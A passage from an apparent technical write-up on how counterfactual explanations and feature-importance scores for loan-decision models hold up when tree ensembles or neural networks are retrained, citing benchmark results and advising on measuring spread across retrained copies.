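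RobX held up best, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals valid in every test. In its stricter setting it also produced the most distant counterfactuals on every dataset. BetaRCE's validity stayed above 91%.

The benchmark covers only neural networks, because two of the methods require them. Dutta and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of change matters for boosted trees too. On HELOC, 71% of Feature Tweaking's counterfactuals survived retraining without ten of the training rows, 50% survived retraining with one training setting changed, and 19% survived retraining on the other half of the data.

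No counterfactual can or should survive every change. If the economy collapses, a bank has good reason to stop lending on its old terms. After ordinary retraining, though, the bank could honour its earlier counterfactuals if it kept a record of them. Dutta and colleagues object that this takes a lot of storage and that two almost identical applicants could get different decisions. Storage seems a minor problem for a bank. The unequal treatment is more serious, but it is also serious to refuse someone who did exactly what the bank suggested.

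### What retraining does to feature scores

Feature scores may survive retraining better than the counterfactuals they are derived from. In the example at the start of this section, the counterfactual failed, but the distance rose by only 0.02. Small boundary shifts also tend to cancel when averaged over applicants, because they go up for some and down for others.

Spurious boundaries are a bigger problem, because they can appear in one model and be missing from the next. Suppose the bank trains five copies of the loan model, and one of them has the extra tree that adds 3 to the sum for any income between 53 and 54. In that copy, the single-feature distance for income falls from 0.25 to 0.18 for P1 and from 0.08 to 0.01 for P2, and stays at 0.05 for P3. Income's score, the average of these distances, is 0.08 in that copy and 0.127 in the other four. Debt scores 0.167 in all five, so the two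 features keep the same ranking even though income's score changes.

It therefore makes sense to calculate the scores for several retrained models and report the spread as well as the average. The exact scan is fast enough that training will probably take most of the extra computing time. A new random seed is enough to produce a different random forest. XGBoost may return the same model for every seed unless its settings include some randomness, so it is better to resample its training data.

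The number of copies needed depends on how rare a weakness the engineer wants to find. With five copies, there is a 97% chance that at least one has a boundary that appears in half of all models, but only a 41% chance for a boundary that appears in a tenth of them. With thirty copies, the chance of finding the rarer boundary rises to 96%.

The tested inputs and feature ranges should be the same for every copy of the model. Some inputs will change class between copies. It's better to report their share separately than to leave them out, because they tend to be the inputs closest to a boundary, and omitting them would make the model look more robust than it is.

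Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark uses a helpful method for measuring spread. They calculate one result per trained model and then the standard deviation across models, because all results from the same model depend on that model. Testing 10,000 applicants on a single forest doesn't show how much the results would change with another forest.

The score of the model in use is still needed alongside the average, because an applicant can exploit the band between 53 and 54 for as long as the bank keeps that copy, even if no other copy has it. The bank can compare the copies to decide what to do about the weakness. If only one copy out of thirty has it, retraining will probably remove it, but if all thirty do, it must come from the data or the training method.

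No published study seems to report how much single-feature distances or flip rates for tree ensembles vary across retrained models. Forel and colleagues come closest. They trained new forests for each repetition of their experiments, but their comparison with permutation importance shows only the average change in each feature. Rajhans and Khawarev repeated their tests with five random seeds, but their scores describe whole models rather than single features.
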